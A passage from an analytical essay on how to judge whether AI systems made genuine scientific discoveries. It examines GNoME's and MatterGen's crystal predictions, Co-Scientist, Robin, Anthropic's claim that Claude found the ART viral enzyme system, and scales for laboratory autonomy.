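| New in function or use | Search for the use, and compare the measured property with that of the closest known relative | A new compound may do nothing that an old one doesn't do better |

Each of the first four grades is harder to meet than the one before it. The last is separate because a new compound isn't necessarily useful, and existing drugs can have new uses.

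For crystals, Antypov, Vasylenko and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Crystalline Inorganic Solids in the Digital Age*, also separate new compositions from new structures. A chemist who gradually changes the composition of a known crystal while keeping its structure takes little risk and may improve the crystal's properties. New structures matter because they give chemists new starting points for such changes. Antypov and colleagues reserve the word "discovery" for materials that someone has made in a laboratory, so they count computer predictions as candidates.

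A database search can easily miss earlier work. For *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues at the University of Florida tried to make 34 compounds that databases listed as stable or nearly so. They had screened out known compounds mainly by using those databases. A later, more thorough search found papers in which other chemists had already reported three of their products. One of the three, a compound of yttrium, tin and copper, was already in the ICSD, the catalogue of measured crystals, but the Materials Project had labelled it "theoretical".

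### Searching under another formula

A compound can also hide behind the way someone writes its formula. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, show how to find the older relatives of a predicted crystal. One of GNoME's predictions has the formula Tb<sub>16</sub>Ho(ErIr<sub>4</sub>)<sub>3</sub>, which looks like nothing in the literature. The brackets suggest that erbium and iridium form a unit, but they don't, so the first step is to multiply them out:

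$$\mathrm{Tb_{16}Ho(ErIr_4)_3 = Tb_{16}HoEr_3Ir_{12}}$$

Terbium, holmium and erbium are all rare-earth metals, which resemble each other so closely that they normally mix at random in a crystal. Writing Ln for any of them gives 20 rare-earth atoms for every 12 of iridium:

$$\mathrm{Ln_{20}Ir_{12} = 4 \times Ln_5Ir_3}$$

Chemists have reported Ln<sub>5</sub>Ir<sub>3</sub> compounds for nearly every rare earth (Ln). The last step is to compare the dimensions of the crystals' repeating units. The predicted crystal's unit measures 10.92 by 6.38 ångströms and that of the known Tb<sub>5</sub>Ir<sub>3</sub> measures 10.905 by 6.299, differences of about 0.1% and 1.3%.

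The same method works for other elements that resemble each other. Hafnium and zirconium are almost interchangeable, and niobium often occupies the same sites in metal-rich compounds. If all three count as zirconium, the predicted Hf<sub>4</sub>Ir<sub>8</sub>N<sub>4</sub>NbZr<sub>11</sub> reduces to Zr<sub>4</sub>Ir<sub>2</sub>N, which chemists described in 1967. GNoME's version has a slanted repeating unit with a quarter of the volume, so a search on dimensions alone would have missed the match. Arsenates often have the same structures as phosphates, and a predicted potassium neodymium arsenate has nearly the same structure as a phosphate from 1976. When the formula doesn't help, a search by symmetry and dimensions may still work.

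### GNoME's 380,000 crystals

Google DeepMind's GNoME produced 2.2 million crystal structures that calculations rated as stable compared with those in the Materials Project. About 380,000 remained stable when compared with the other new structures too, meaning that no mixture of other known or predicted compounds with the same elements had a lower calculated energy. In their *Nature* paper, GNoME's developers called the result "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials* (2023) reported that the system had trained on crystals of up to four elements but could also predict crystals of five or six, which Ekin Dogus Cubuk of DeepMind said people had found difficult to discover.

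Cheetham and Seshadri, two materials chemists, found "scant evidence" of any prediction that was novel, credible and useful. They looked through 250 of the 2,047 entries that DeepMind had described in detail, then drew ten at random from the full list of 384,870. For all ten, they found a known crystal in the ICSD with essentially the same structure. The predicted version usually had lower symmetry, because the calculation had assigned similar elements to separate sites. Cheetham and Seshadri thought this ordering very unlikely at the temperatures used to make such compounds.

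A sample of ten is too small to rule out tens of thousands of new structures in GNoME's list. If a quarter of the list had new structures, a random draw of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time (0.75<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.06). A compound with a known structure can also be new if its composition is new. The critics' case therefore depends on their judgement that the elements would mix, which would make many entries minor variations on known materials.

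The symmetry of the whole list is better evidence for Cheetham and Seshadri's judgement. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's output, which account for about a third of the entries, all lack a centre of inversion, a point through which every atom has a matching partner on the opposite side. Only one of the 24 most common types in the ICSD lacks such a centre, and it accounts for 1% of known structures. Artificial order would produce this kind of difference.

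Many of the other entries are impractical. Cheetham and Seshadri counted 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that are available only in minute quantities, and another 23,529 of technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up nearly 11% of the list. They also objected to the word "materials", which chemists normally reserve for compounds with a demonstrated use. However, they found the overall compositions credible and the underlying approach sound, and they expected the list to contain some strikingly new compounds, though they had not yet found one.

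Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, estimated how much of the list has the disorder problem. They trained a neural network on 118,684 measured crystals to predict from a formula alone whether elements would share sites. It was right for 90% of the crystals held back for testing, compared with 65% for calling every crystal ordered. They then applied it to an enlarged GNoME list of 554,054 structures and to the computed entries in the Materials Project.

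| Collection | Share disordered |
|---|---|
| Measured crystals used to train and test the network | 35% (observed) |
| Materials Project entries with no match in the ICSD | 39–47% (predicted) |
| GNoME | 80–84% (predicted) |

The lower figure in each range comes from a stricter setting, at which the network wrongly flagged just under 5% of ordered crystals in the test. Errors of that size can't explain GNoME's 80%. If *p* is the true share of disordered compounds and the network catches every one of them, then

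$$p + 0.05\,(1-p) = 0.80$$

which gives *p* ≈ 0.79, and the true share would be higher still if the network missed some. But this assumes that the network is as accurate on GNoME's formulas as on the test crystals. Jakob and colleagues warn that GNoME's formulas are very different from those in the training data, which makes the estimate uncertain. One reason for the difference is that GNoME's formulas tend to contain more elements, and in measured crystals disorder becomes more common as the number of elements rises. The five- and six-element crystals that DeepMind highlighted at the launch are thus among those most at risk.

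A compound predicted to be disordered may still be new. Jakob and colleagues say the calculation also still has some value, because the ordered version can help to estimate a disordered material's properties.

DeepMind defends GNoME by citing compounds that chemists have made. In slides from October 2024, Muratahan Aykol (2024), one of GNoME's developers, said that 736 of the predicted materials had already been made in laboratories. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) matched 17 GNoME structures to compounds that chemists had recently added to the ICSD. These matches are good evidence that the calculations can identify real compounds, but a compound that other people made independently is not a discovery by GNoME. Aykol also cited new chlorides of four elements, which chemists made in experiments guided by GNoME's predicted stabilities. These chlorides are better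 evidence of novelty, but there are only a handful of them.

The Florida experiment, published in November 2026, gives a rough idea of what to expect from such lists, although its 34 targets came from other databases. Di Gianluca and colleagues melted the elements together in an electric arc and counted a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three compounds met that standard, all containing platinum. A fourth product had an unreported structure, but chemists had listed its composition in 1974. Ten targets apparently formed disordered structures related to the predicted ones, though the x-ray results were inconclusive for three of them, and eleven separated into other substances.

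Eleven of the 34 targets had a low predicted risk of disorder (according to the network that Jakob and colleagues had trained), a calculated energy below that of their competitors, and a structure calculated to be stable under small vibrations. Eight of those eleven formed either the predicted structure or a close alternative with the same composition, and none of the other 23 did. The team worked out this filter from the same 34 results, so it needs a test on new targets. If it works on those, chemists could use it to pick promising candidates from a list like GNoME's, which is the best use for the list as it stands. The claim that GNoME multiplied the number of known materials by ten has not held up.

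### MatterGen's tantalum chromium oxide

MatterGen, which Microsoft researchers presented in *Nature* in January 2025, generates crystal structures with properties that a user specifies, such as high resistance to compression. It starts with a random arrangement of atoms and turns it into a plausible crystal step by step. To demonstrate the model, the team chose one prediction, TaCr<sub>2</sub>O<sub>6</sub>, and made it by heating chromium metal with tantalum oxide. They reported that the tantalum and chromium had mixed at random in the product, which they presented as a disordered version of a new compound.

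Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that chemists had known Microsoft's material for more than fifty years. In 1971 French chemists reported an oxide with tantalum and chromium in equal amounts, mixed at random, and a Soviet group worked out its structure in 1972. The repeating unit of that oxide is 4.638 ångströms wide and 3.018 high, while that of Microsoft's material is 4.640 wide and 3.036 high. The atoms in the two structures seem to be in different places at first, but they line up when one structure is turned by 90 degrees.

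Microsoft's researchers had tried to prevent this kind of mistake by comparing predictions with a reference set that included the ICSD, using software that could match an ordered structure to a disordered one. A referee of the *Nature* paper had asked how they would tell apart compounds that differed only slightly in which atoms occupied which sites. The 1972 structure was in the reference set, but the check did not flag it. Juelsholt blames the software's handling of disorder and of the repeating unit, which crystallographers can draw in several equally correct ways. The two formulas also have different proportions of metal, so a search for the exact formula would have missed the 1972 structure.

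Juelsholt's title states that MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset", but his evidence supports a slightly weaker claim. The 1972 entry he identifies was in the reference set for checking novelty, while the training data contained three ordered versions of the same oxide, which researchers had created for calculations. These versions have one tantalum atom for each chromium atom and the prediction has one for every two, so MatterGen had trained on close relatives of its prediction.

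He also disputes what Microsoft made. The team's analysis of the x-ray pattern gave the intended proportions, with 2% chromium oxide by weight left over. But they had set the vibration of every atom to zero, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated proportions. With realistic vibrations, Juelsholt found that tantalum made up 43% of the metal atoms in the crystal, compared with 33% in the target, and that the sample contained 10% chromium oxide. These numbers are consistent with each other, because the crystal and the leftover oxide together hold about 1.8 chromium atoms for each tantalum atom, close to the 2 in the target formula. But Juelsholt had to guess at a correction for the x-ray instrument, and he acknowledges that his composition may be wrong too.

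Even the intended proportions would have been new only in a narrow sense. Tantalum and chromium oxides form a continuous series, so anyone can name a ratio that nobody has made. Juelsholt would call a new member significant if nobody had considered that combination of elements or that part of the series before, or if the exact ratio gave a better property. Chemists had already explored this series. The product was also no better on the property Microsoft measured, with a resistance to compression of 169 gigapascals, compared with 181 for the known equal-parts oxide.

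Two other 2026 papers accept the main point. Di Gianluca and colleagues write that chemists had already made a disordered form of the compound in 1971, and *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* uses the case to show that generative models still can't handle disorder. Juelsholt did not contact Microsoft's team before publishing, so his paper doesn't include their answer. His objection covers one of the many compounds MatterGen has proposed. Among its other public predictions, the only previously reported compounds he found were a group of iron-based oxides, which Microsoft's team had itself described as probably ordered versions of disordered crystals.

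### Known answers and known parts

A system can produce a correct result by recovering an answer that already exists, by combining known facts for the first time, or by finding something that those facts did not imply. MatterGen's oxide is mostly a recovery. The Florida group's platinum compounds are new findings, because someone had to make them to learn whether the predictions were right.

Leakage occurs when answers reach a system through its training data, the prompt or papers it looks up during a run. Researchers can use a text search to look for an exact copy of the answer. Leakage is harder to detect when the training data contains the answer in other words or another notation, as with MatterGen's rotated crystal. The wording of a question can also give away part of the answer, because a specialist who already knows the solution tends to mention the relevant facts and leave out the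 distracting ones.

Recovered answers are still useful. When a system finds known compounds it hasn't seen, researchers can check its answers against existing results, which they can't do for unknown compounds. A system can also help scientists by showing them a result from a 1971 paper they had never come across, provided it presents the result as old. If it presents the result as new, a chemist may spend months remaking a known compound.

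Much of ordinary science consists of combining existing ideas. A biologist who connects a paper on eye disease with one on cell movement may have an idea that neither author had, and the idea may be right. Drug repurposing depends on such connections, with the advantage that people have already studied the safety of existing drugs. But a new combination is only a hypothesis until someone tests it. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* warns that people may mistake an idea for a discovery when it is only ready for the laboratory.

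### Co-Scientist and the borrowed tails

The researchers who put a question to Google's Co-Scientist already knew the answer. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London study stretches of DNA that spread between bacteria by using bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A bacteriophage packs its DNA into a shell and uses a tail to attach to a host, and each kind of tail fits only certain bacteria. Yet the same mobile DNA turns up in very different species. After years of experiments, the Imperial group found that the DNA travels in shells that can pick up tails from different bacteriophages, which lets it enter different hosts.

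The group had not yet published this result when they put the question to Co-Scientist, which proposed the same mechanism. Penadés was so startled that he wrote to Google to ask whether it had access to his computer. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) explain that they used an unpublished result because it let them check the AI's hypothesis immediately, whereas validating one can otherwise take decades.

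Under this design, the system could not have read the finished result, but it could still have read parts of the answer in earlier work. Penadés's group had published a paper in 2023 on how this family of mobile DNA "steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature", and Co-Scientist received that paper as input. At the time, the researchers thought the DNA could take tails only from bacteriophages infecting the same cell. They later learned that it could also use tails floating outside the cell, which explained how it reached other species.

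The system therefore had to extend a published idea by one step. The people who knew the subject best had been stuck at that step, but this may have been because of their own assumption about where the tails came from. A system that ignored the assumption could reach the right answer without any special insight. Someone could test this by giving the same papers to microbiologists outside the group, or by running the system again without the 2023 paper. If outsiders quickly made the same guess, the system's answer came mostly from the papers it was given.

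Popular accounts went further than this evidence allows. The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, which introduces an interview with Penadés and Costa, credits the system with forming the hypothesis "entirely on its own". Dolan's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* (2025) contrasts the AI's speed with the decade the scientists had needed. That decade included the experiments that showed the answer was true. Co-Scientist did none of those experiments, and without them nobody could have known which of its hypotheses to believe.

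The claim has since gone through peer review. The study with Penadés appeared in *Cell* in 2025, and *Nature* accepted Google's general account of the system, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, which other researchers were citing as a 2026 publication by June. Publication does not change what the system had read, so the bacterial result is still best described as a correct extension of published work, one the scientists had already reached independently. In Google's other tests, Co-Scientist proposed drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia and targets for treating liver fibrosis, and researchers then tested some of them on cells or on miniature lab-grown livers. These tests avoid one weakness of the bacterial study because nobody involved had the results in advance, but each proposal still needs its own literature search to check whether it was new.

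### Robin and ripasudil

FutureHouse's Robin suggested a new use for an existing drug when it was given the task of finding treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. A layer of cells behind the retina normally swallows and breaks down the waste that light-sensing cells shed, a process called phagocytosis. *Robin* (2025) reports that the system proposed boosting this process with ROCK inhibitors, drugs that block an enzyme involved in cell shape and movement. Ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribed for glaucoma, had the strongest effect of the compounds tested.

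The team carefully limit their claim of novelty. They write that Robin was the first to propose ROCK inhibitors for the dry form of macular degeneration "for their effect on phagocytosis", so the claim covers only the link between the drug class, the dry form and this mechanism. The drug was not new, and the team acknowledge that other researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form, in which abnormal blood vessels grow into the retina, and for related diseases.

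A single earlier paper making the same link would refute the claim, so the search has to be broad. It should include ripasudil's development code, K-115, as well as fasudil and other drugs that block the same enzyme. Authors may write "Rho kinase" for ROCK, or "geographic atrophy" for the advanced dry disease. The search should also cover research on retinal cells, because a biologist could have reported that a ROCK inhibitor increases phagocytosis without mentioning macular degeneration. The proposed treatment would then still be new, but a much smaller step from published work.

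FutureHouse describes Robin's idea as evidence that the system can generate hypotheses "by synthesizing insights already present in the scientific literature", and does not present it as more than a recombination. That description is fair, and a plausible new use for an approved drug is useful even if every component of the idea had already been published.

Robin proposed hypotheses and assays, and scientists did the laboratory work. Finch, one of Robin's components, then analysed the data, though it depended heavily on prompts written by specialists in the field. The results informed the next round of proposals. The team's claim to have automated discovery therefore covers the planning and the analysis, but not the laboratory work.

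A peer-reviewed version of the Robin study, which *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* cites, followed in 2026. The experiments support the claim that ripasudil increases phagocytosis in retinal cells in a dish. Trials in patients would be needed to show whether it slows vision loss.

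## Checking who found it first: Claude and a viral enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI, Claude, had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in viruses that no biologist appeared to have noticed. Within days, a researcher in Copenhagen replied that his team had already found it but had not yet published the work. A literature search can't settle a dispute like this, because any earlier work would be in private files.

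### What the agents did

The agents were looking for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, the reverse of the usual direction. Bacteria often use these enzymes to defend themselves against viruses, and biologists have turned some of them into laboratory tools. In bacteria, the gene for a reverse transcriptase often lies next to a gene for a partner protein and a stretch of DNA that the cell copies into RNA but doesn't use to make protein. Biologists looking for new systems therefore examine the DNA on either side of the enzyme's gene.

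In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why they gave this job to a language model. Researchers usually search large DNA databases with software that finds relatives of a known system and sorts them by features chosen in advance, so it misses anything odd outside those features. A specialist reading the sequences might catch these oddities, but no specialist can read billions of sequences. The team wanted to know whether Claude could both run the software and spot the oddities.

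In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) gives the paper's account of the run. In a single research brief, the team asked Claude to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters (groups of similar proteins). For each task, one agent planned and did the work and a second reviewed it, and the agents could open new tasks as they went. They worked for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 sessions. They recovered about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read. Anthropic's announcement gave rounder figures of about 950 agents, 3,500 candidate systems and 20 reports.

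The finding came from a side line of inquiry. One agent was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". A language model receives DNA as a string of letters, so "by eye" means it picked out the repeats from the text itself. The agent then counted them, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report.

Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in jumbo phages, bacteriophages with unusually large genomes, and has three parts: the reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 repeating units, each about 200 DNA letters long. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for gene editing. A CRISPR array stores short sequences that the cell copies into RNA, and these RNAs guide an enzyme to matching DNA. ART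 lacks the *cas* genes, which lie near CRISPR arrays and encode the proteins that carry out this process.

### What people did, and what the bench work showed

People chose reverse transcriptases as the test case, wrote the brief, reviewed the agents' reports and did all the experiments. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the company's statement that "all of the lab work is performed by human scientists".

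Those scientists found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. They also looked at data that other researchers had published on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. Fifteen minutes after infection, RNAs from the array made up as much as 8% of all the phage's RNA, according to Constantin. This is good evidence that the array is more than a leftover stretch of DNA, since a virus is unlikely to make so much RNA that has no function. Part of the evidence also comes from data that researchers collected without Anthropic's claim in mind.

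The team has not yet shown what ART does, whether the enzyme is active, or whether it acts on the short RNAs. Calling the three parts a "system" is therefore an inference from their being side by side in the genome. Biologists often make this inference, because genes that stay together in many different viruses usually work together, but it needs testing. There is also no evidence that ART can edit genes.

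### How Anthropic described it

Anthropic has described the finding in several ways, and some of the descriptions claim more than others.

| Where | Who gets the credit | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Title of the paper | "Autonomous AI agents" | "reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays" |
| Abstract of the paper | Language models, which can "initiate biological discoveries" | "a novel family of jumbo-phage RTs" (reverse transcriptases) |
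| Headline and opening of the announcement | Claude, "with only high-level direction from our scientists" | "a novel enzyme system" |
| Further down the announcement | Claude, which "appears to be the first to notice" | An array and a partner protein beside an enzyme that earlier studies had identified |
| Post by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | "Claude-led discovery" | Molecular machinery with a possible future use in gene editing |

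The fourth row fits the evidence best. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, so the new part is what lies beside it. The abstract's phrase "novel family" is compatible with this, because an enzyme can appear in earlier studies without anyone recognising that it belongs to a distinct group. But a reader who sees only the headline will probably think that Claude found a new enzyme that is known to work.

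Some news reports broadened the claim further. SEJ's *Anthropic AI Is Teaching Itself Biology. Now It's Made Its First Discovery* (2026) quotes a report that the viral genes produce "enzymes that work in a new way", although nobody has shown that the enzyme works at all. Journalists also gave Claude different amounts of credit. Reuters wrote only that Claude "helped" in *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026), whereas Bassi (2026) wrote in Smithsonian magazine's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that the AI had made the discovery "mostly on its own".

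Anthropic later edited the announcement lightly. On the first day, the page's description, the short text that search engines can display under a link, was a general line about the company. By 7 October, Anthropic had replaced it with one saying that Claude agents "found an enzyme system whose function is still unknown". The announcement had included this caveat from the start, so the edit made it more prominent without changing the claim. The headline and the phrase "only high-level direction" were still there on 28 October.

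The team also posted the paper on bioRxiv, a public server for biology papers that have not been peer reviewed. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) dates the posting to 11 October and describes a survey of the same 1.9 billion protein clusters. bioRxiv keeps every version of a paper, so readers will be able to see any later change to the claims of novelty or autonomy.

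### Mestre's claim to have found it first

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recognised specialist in these enzymes, studied them for his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen. *Landscape of retron diversity across the SPIRE microbial metagenome resource* credits Mestre and colleagues with the classification of retrons, a group of bacterial reverse transcriptases that come with their own RNA and partner proteins. They defined 13 types from 1,928 reference sequences. Someone who had done that work could well have looked beside the same viral enzyme and seen the same array.

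According to Recul, Mestre told CNN that his unpublished work describes the same viral signatures as Anthropic's paper. He denied that the two groups were just studying similar proteins. "It is essentially the same finding," he said.

Mestre's claim depends on whether his team had recorded the array and the partner gene as well as the enzyme. Work on the enzyme alone would not conflict with Anthropic's claim, because the company acknowledges that the enzyme was already in the literature. Some press accounts of the team's work are therefore more relevant than others. Bot Mutiny reports that the team had worked on "the same enzymes" for four years, while Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that it had studied the same structures since 2022.

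Drafts could show this if they identify the same family of enzymes, describe the repeats and the neighbouring gene, and carry a date that does not depend on Mestre's word, such as the date of an email to a supervisor or a copy on a university server. Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account, so Anthropic's records may also help to date them. An independent specialist could compare the drafts with the paper in confidence, which would let Mestre prove his case without publicly revealing the rest of his unpublished research. In mid-October, Recul wrote that no outsider could yet compare the two bodies of evidence, and the question still appeared to be open in early December.

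Scientists usually give priority to whoever publishes first, since other people can't check or use a result they have never seen. By that rule, Anthropic's team gets the credit for ART, even if Mestre's drafts turn out to be older. This can be hard on doctoral students, who may spend years on an analysis before publishing any of it. But Anthropic also wrote that Claude "appears to be the first to notice" the array, which is a claim about what other people had seen, not what they had published. If the drafts match, that claim is wrong and the company should correct it. ART would then have been new to the literature but already known to specialists, and these two standards of novelty are easy to confuse.

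Older drafts would not show that Claude had help. Different groups often find the same thing independently, and a match makes the finding more likely to be real. When Google's Co-Scientist proposed the mechanism that José Penadés's group had found but not yet published, many people took the match as a sign of the system's ability. The same reasoning would apply to Claude if it had no access to Mestre's results.

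### Whether Claude learned it from his conversations

Mestre had used Claude extensively during his doctorate. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that he wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations. Anthropic denies this. Mestre said he would stop using Claude anyway.

According to Recul, he does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and he says he can't show that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on much more existing scientific knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

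Mestre's conversations could have reached the agents through the model's training data, if Anthropic had included them, and the model could then have absorbed the idea without anyone at the company knowing. Someone with access to the conversations could also have read them and used them to write the brief, but that would be deliberate copying, which Mestre does not allege.

The paper contains some evidence against the training route. Yoon and colleagues write that the session transcripts show Claude identifying the repeats by examining the DNA directly. They also measured internal signals in Claude Mythos 5, the model the agents ran on, and attribute the behaviour to signals that respond to repeated DNA. If these signals respond to repeats in general, the model could have noticed the array without an earlier description of ART.

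This evidence makes independent discovery more likely, but it explains only how the model could recognise a repeat once the DNA was in front of it. Training could still have influenced which stretch of DNA the agent read, or how interesting it rated the repeats. All six people who signed the paper work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so outsiders have reason to want the evidence checked, as they would with any company's report on its own product.

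A training-data audit would be the most direct check. The auditors would first find out whether the settings on Mestre's account allowed Anthropic to train on his conversations, and whether those conversations took place before the company finished collecting data for Mythos 5. If both were true, they would search the data for exact wording, paraphrases and DNA sequences from his drafts. If none of his text was there, they could rule out training as the way it reached the model. Finding his text would not prove that the model had used it, but Anthropic could no longer present the result as free of outside help.

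Two experiments would be easier than an audit, although less conclusive. Researchers could give the same DNA to an older version of Claude, trained before Mestre's conversations, and see whether it also flags the array. They could also ask Mythos 5 what lies beside the viral enzyme without showing it the DNA or letting it search. The agent's literature search had apparently found no description of the array, so a correct and detailed answer would suggest that the model had learned about it from an unpublished source.

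### How much the experts steered the search

Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin made a different objection, which doesn't depend on Mestre having used Claude. According to Recul, he thinks such systems do "grunt work" very well when specialists direct them, and he pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

Expert knowledge could have shaped the search before it started. The team chose a family of enzymes that often has interesting neighbours, and built the software in which the agents ran. Anthropic writes that it formed one team to work on "everything from training Claude in biology to running experiments in the lab", so the people who ran the search belonged to a team that also taught the model biology. This makes it harder to say how much of the judgement came from the model, though it isn't improper, since human biologists learn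 from experts too.

How much credit the model deserves depends on what the brief said. Constantin's summary makes it sound short and general, but initial prompts can be very detailed. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, a report from August 2026, describes a project in which Claude designed small proteins that stick to chosen targets, with "minimal human involvement" after a prompt of roughly 30,000 tokens, or perhaps 20,000 words of English. The agents were following an expert's plan if the ART brief told them to examine the DNA beside each enzyme for repeats, but if it only asked for new reverse transcriptase systems, the model itself decided to treat the repeats as important.

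The run gives Anthropic's side some support. The agents worked for 21.5 hours with nobody correcting them, and found ART on a side path rather than by scoring partner proteins. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told reporters that the shift was real, because an agent had taken a broad direction and then used its own judgement about what mattered in the data. That description fits the search, if the brief was as broad as it appears, but not the choice of subject, the decision about which reports to pursue or the laboratory work. The announcement describes the company's aim as a way of working in which "agents collaborate with humans in every step of the process", which is closer to what happened than the word "autonomously".

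Full transcripts, together with the exact brief, would show where each idea came from. They should include earlier trial runs, because a team can learn from a failed run what to write in the next prompt. The August report is a useful precedent. Anthropic published the prompt and the data, and listed what people had done during the project. They had fixed infrastructure problems, ordered the finished designs for testing, and approved certain requests from Claude, such as network access. With the same information about ART, a specialist could judge whether the direction was really "high-level".

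### When a pattern counts as a discovery

Many biologists cared less about who had seen the pattern first than about whether seeing it was much of a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* describes a widely shared post in which one biologist argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery comes from working out what the system does. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

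The history of CRISPR, which Anthropic uses as a comparison, supports both sides. Japanese researchers reported the odd repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987. Experiments did not show until 2007 that bacteria use them to recognise viruses, and gene editing followed in 2012. The researchers in 1987 did not know what the repeats were for, and biologists remember their paper because of what came later. But nobody could have studied the function of CRISPR without first noticing the repeats. If the 1987 report was a discovery, then ART is also one, of the same limited kind.

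People could separately test whether ART was easy to notice. Programs that search DNA for repeats have existed for decades, and someone could run one on the DNA around all 200,000 clusters and count how many arrays it flags. If ART came near the top of a short list, the critics would be right that the search needed no special insight. The agent's ability to pick out ART would look more valuable if the program returned thousands of uninteresting repeats.

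Feng Zhang of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who helped to develop CRISPR as a gene-editing tool, was among the more favourable outside readers. According to Recul, he called the work "genuinely intriguing" and thought it merited further investigation. *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026), an article for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that he saw it as an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biological discovery. His opinion matters because he knows from experience how repeats of this kind can lead to a useful tool. But he was praising a contribution and a promising lead, which is compatible with what the critics say about function.

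Anthropic argues for ART's importance by analogy. It writes that only a handful of other systems combine these features, and that all of them are programmable and can cut, copy or paste DNA. The analogy is a good reason to study ART next but a weak basis for predicting what it does, because the sample is small and biologists are more likely to have studied the systems that looked useful. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results "don't demonstrate gene editing or provide a mechanistic picture of exactly what's happening".

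A functional study by any group would settle this point. Biologists would need to show that the enzyme is active, and find out whether it copies the array's RNAs into DNA and whether the short RNAs lead it to particular targets, as CRISPR's guides do. They could remove the enzyme, the partner gene or the array from the phage, one at a time, to see how each loss affects infection. If the short RNAs do guide the enzyme, biologists may remember the agents' report as the first sign of an important system. If the array is unrelated to the enzyme, the agents will have found a real pattern but not an enzyme system.

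## Checking what "autonomous" means

Anthropic wrote that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the ART system, although people chose the subject and did all the laboratory work. In papers on AI-run laboratories, "autonomous" can mean that the equipment runs unattended, or that software chooses the next experiment, chooses the goal, or judges the result. A paper that demonstrates only one of these can lead readers to assume the other three.

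A laboratory can have one kind of autonomy without the others. A robot that follows a fixed script can run unattended without making decisions. In other laboratories, software picks every experiment and a student carries each one out by hand. A-Lab chose its own follow-up recipes, but people selected its targets and rechecked its results.

### Who is in the loop, and for how long

*Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* (Volk and Abolhasani, 2024) classifies laboratories by what a person has to do in each round of experiments. In a piecewise system, a person gives the data to the software and then sets up the experiment it selects. In a semi-closed loop, the software and the equipment communicate directly, but someone must still take a measurement or reset the apparatus before the next round. A closed loop runs each round without human intervention. A self-motivated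 system would also set its own scientific objectives, and Volk and Abolhasani wrote that no platform had done this.

More autonomy is not always better. A piecewise system suits expensive experiments and unreliable equipment because a person can catch a bad instruction before it wastes a sample. Closed loops are harder to build, but they produce data fast enough for methods that need a lot of it.

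Volk and Abolhasani also want papers to give four figures for how long the system can run. An unassisted lifetime is how long the platform works without help, and an assisted lifetime is how long it works if people tend it. Each can be demonstrated, meaning the platform has run for that long, or theoretical, meaning it should last that long if, for example, the chemicals did not run out. For one of their own reactors, they report a demonstrated unassisted lifetime of two days and an assisted one of up to a month. One ingredient spoiled within two days, so a person had to keep making fresh batches, but the reactor could otherwise run for the month without stopping or cleaning.

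Canty and colleagues noted that many groups leave out restocking when they call a loop closed. By that convention, a less careful paper could have described the same reactor as running autonomously for a month, even though someone had to come in about 15 times.

This scheme covers only the loop itself, not what people did before and after it. People may have spent a year preparing the goal, ingredients and measure of success that a closed loop depends on. Few papers supply the figures the scheme requires. Volk and Abolhasani found that most papers reported little about their equipment beyond what the experiment required.

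### Levels borrowed from self-driving cars

Most other scales copy the six levels that car engineers use for driving automation. *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* (Beal and Rogers, 2020) adapts them to biology laboratories. At Level 0, people do nearly everything. At Level 3, the machine runs several rounds of experiments and calls for a person only when something unusual happens. At Level 4, it works like a laboratory assistant, and at Level 5, people only set goals and receive results. Beal and Rogers thought a few systems had reached Level 3 or 4, but compared them to cars on a closed test course because they were fragile and narrow and took a lot of work to set up.

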